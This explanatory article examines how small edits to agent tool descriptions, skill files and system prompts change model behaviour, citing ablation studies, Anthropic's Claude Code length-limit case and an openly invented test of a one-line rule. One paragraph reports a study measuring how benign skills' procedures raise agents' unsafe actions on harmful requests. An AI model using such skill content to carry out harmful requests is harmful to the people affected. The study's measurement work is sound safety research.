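| "This function should be called whenever possible." | 71.5% / 23.6% | 49.8% / 25.4% |
| Both claims in one sentence | 78.3% / 10.5% | 66.9% / 8.5% |
| "This function is maintained." | 75.4% / 15.7% | 38.6% / 37.2% |
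| "Developed by Google." | 66.7% / 46.5% | 37.4% / 37.6% |

These sentences add claims, so the edits change the meaning. Changing only a description's tone had little effect. Across ten models, tools with a more professional description had a usage rate of 46.6%, compared with 44.0% for the originals. The test also makes large effects more likely, because a model has no other reason to prefer one of two identical tools.

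Wang, Li and colleagues (2026; a different Wang from the skill revision study) found a similar contrast in *From Docs to Descriptions*. Among tool providers offering the same function, models chose the one with a complete and accurate description 72% of the time, against 20% expected by chance. When the researchers introduced one kind of defect at a time into descriptions, the largest effect on tool selection was 11.6%.

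Renaming a skill can also have no effect. In *Representation Affects Retrieval* (2026), an agent kept choosing a skill called "video-analyze" when it should have used one for analyzing advertisements. Renaming the skill "video-describe" didn't help, perhaps because its description still began with "Analyze videos". A better description can't give a tool a function it lacks. In one example from *AT-AT* (2026), an agent had to find which of a customer's phone lines to change. It still had to ask the user and check two lines after the tool descriptions were improved, but it found the right line immediately when given a new tool that looked up lines by phone number.

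### The Claude Code system prompt in April 2026

A short addition to a system prompt can also do harm that the people who wrote it don't notice. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes such a case. Claude Opus 4.7 tended to write more than its predecessor, so while preparing to release it, Anthropic added two length limits to Claude Code's system prompt: "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and "Keep final responses to ≤100 words unless the task requires more detail".

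Anthropic tested the length limits for several weeks and found no decline on the evaluations it chose. It released the new prompt with Opus 4.7 on April 16. While investigating complaints about Claude Code, the company then removed lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each, using a broader set of evaluations. The length limits had caused a 3% drop on one evaluation for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed them on April 20.

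The complaints began in early March, so this change can't explain all of them. Anthropic also identified two earlier problems, a lower default setting for how much the model reasons and a bug that deleted its past reasoning. It had fixed both by April 10, before the length limits took effect.

The length limits were meant to change the model's behavior, so this case doesn't show sensitivity to a meaning-preserving edit. Unexpectedly, they also affected the quality of the code. Anthropic says that writing more makes Opus 4.7 "smarter on hard problems", so the limits may have cut text that the model was using to work through the task. The first limit might have been more harmful because it had no exception for tasks that needed more detail. Testing each limit separately could check this, but Anthropic doesn't report doing so.

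A drop this small is also hard to detect. If an agent normally solves 70% of tasks, a difference of 3 percentage points between two prompts would be statistically significant only with about 1,800 independent runs of each. Running the same tasks under both prompts would reduce that number. Anthropic doesn't say how many runs it used, or whether the 3% was in percentage points. The drop appeared in two models, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

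Anthropic says the limits hurt coding quality "in combination with other prompt changes". It now runs a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and it plans to release riskier changes gradually.

### What removing a line can reveal

The result of an ablation, such as xAI's removal of lines from Grok's instructions, depends on what else is in the prompt. Suppose that an agent solves 70% of tasks with neither of two lines, 70% with only line A, 70% with only line B, and 67% with both. Adding A to the original prompt would show no effect, but removing A from the final prompt would raise the success rate by 3 points. As with pairs of words, the interaction is

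67 − 70 − 70 + 70 = −3

If something like this happened in Claude Code, tests of the length limits without the other prompt changes would have missed the harm. Anthropic doesn't say whether its early tests included those changes.

Ablation can also make an important rule seem useless. If two lines tell an agent to run the same command, removing either one may change little, while removing both stops the agent from running it. This is probably why deleting duplicate rules had such a small effect in the study by Wang and colleagues.

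*Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) tested whether ordinary skills help agents carry out harmful requests. The researchers fixed which skills each agent received before removing part of the text, so the edits couldn't affect which skills were selected. Removing the step-by-step procedures lowered the rate of unsafe actions by 7.7 to 19.4 points on three benchmarks. Removing the descriptions instead lowered it by 8.0 points on one benchmark but raised it by 4.9 on another, so the consistent drop probably came from losing the procedures and not just from having less text.

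An average across models can hide opposite effects. *Signal or Noise?* (2026) removed different parts of skill files for web development and found that the example code had helped models from DeepSeek and Qwen, helped GPT-5.1 slightly, and hurt Claude Sonnet. The average effect was close to zero, even though the examples affected most of the models.

*Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents* (2026) tests a skill twice, once alone and once among other skills, to separate the value of its content from the effect of its description. If the skill helps much less when others are available, its description may not distinguish it from them well enough.

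### Testing a one-line edit

Suppose a developer adds one line to a skill file for database work: "Run `schema-check` before writing a migration." (A migration is a script that changes a database's structure.) The developer writes a request that needs this check but doesn't mention it, and runs it 200 times with each version of the file in the prompt. The results are invented:

| Version of the file | Runs that used `schema-check` |
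|---|---|
| Old file | 10% |
| Old file, tested again | 12% |
| Old file plus an unrelated line of the same length | 11% |
| Old file plus "The project has a tool called `schema-check`." | 30% |
| Old file plus the new line | 70% |
| Old file plus "Before you write a migration, run `schema-check`." | 67% |

With 200 runs per version, chance can produce differences of up to about 10 points. The unrelated line therefore had no detectable effect, and neither did rewording the rule. The new line raised the rate by 60 points. About 20 points came from telling the model that the tool exists, and the other 40 from telling it to run the tool.

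Other results would suggest other explanations. If naming the tool alone had raised the rate to 70%, the agent probably already tended to check its work but lacked the name of the right command, so changing "run" to "you must run" would be unlikely to help. If the unrelated line had raised the rate to 30%, the developer would have to consider whether adding text or shifting other lines had an effect. If the reworded rule had reached only 40%, the agent would be sensitive to the wording itself, and the developer could change one feature at a time to find out which one mattered.

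The new line might also conflict with an old one, such as "Avoid running unnecessary commands." To test this, the developer could remove the old line from both versions of the file. If the rate stays at 10% without the new rule but rises from 70% to 90% with it, the old line was making the new rule less effective. In that case, an exception for `schema-check` in the old line might work better than a more forceful verb in the new one.

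All these tests put the whole file in the prompt, but a real agent has to choose to open it. If it does so half the time, the new line raises the rate only to 10% + 0.5 × 60%, or 40%. Adding "Use when writing migrations" to the skill's description might get the agent to open the file 90% of the time, which would raise the rate to 64% without any change to the rule. The developer should also try requests unrelated to databases, in case the new description makes the agent open the skill for those too.
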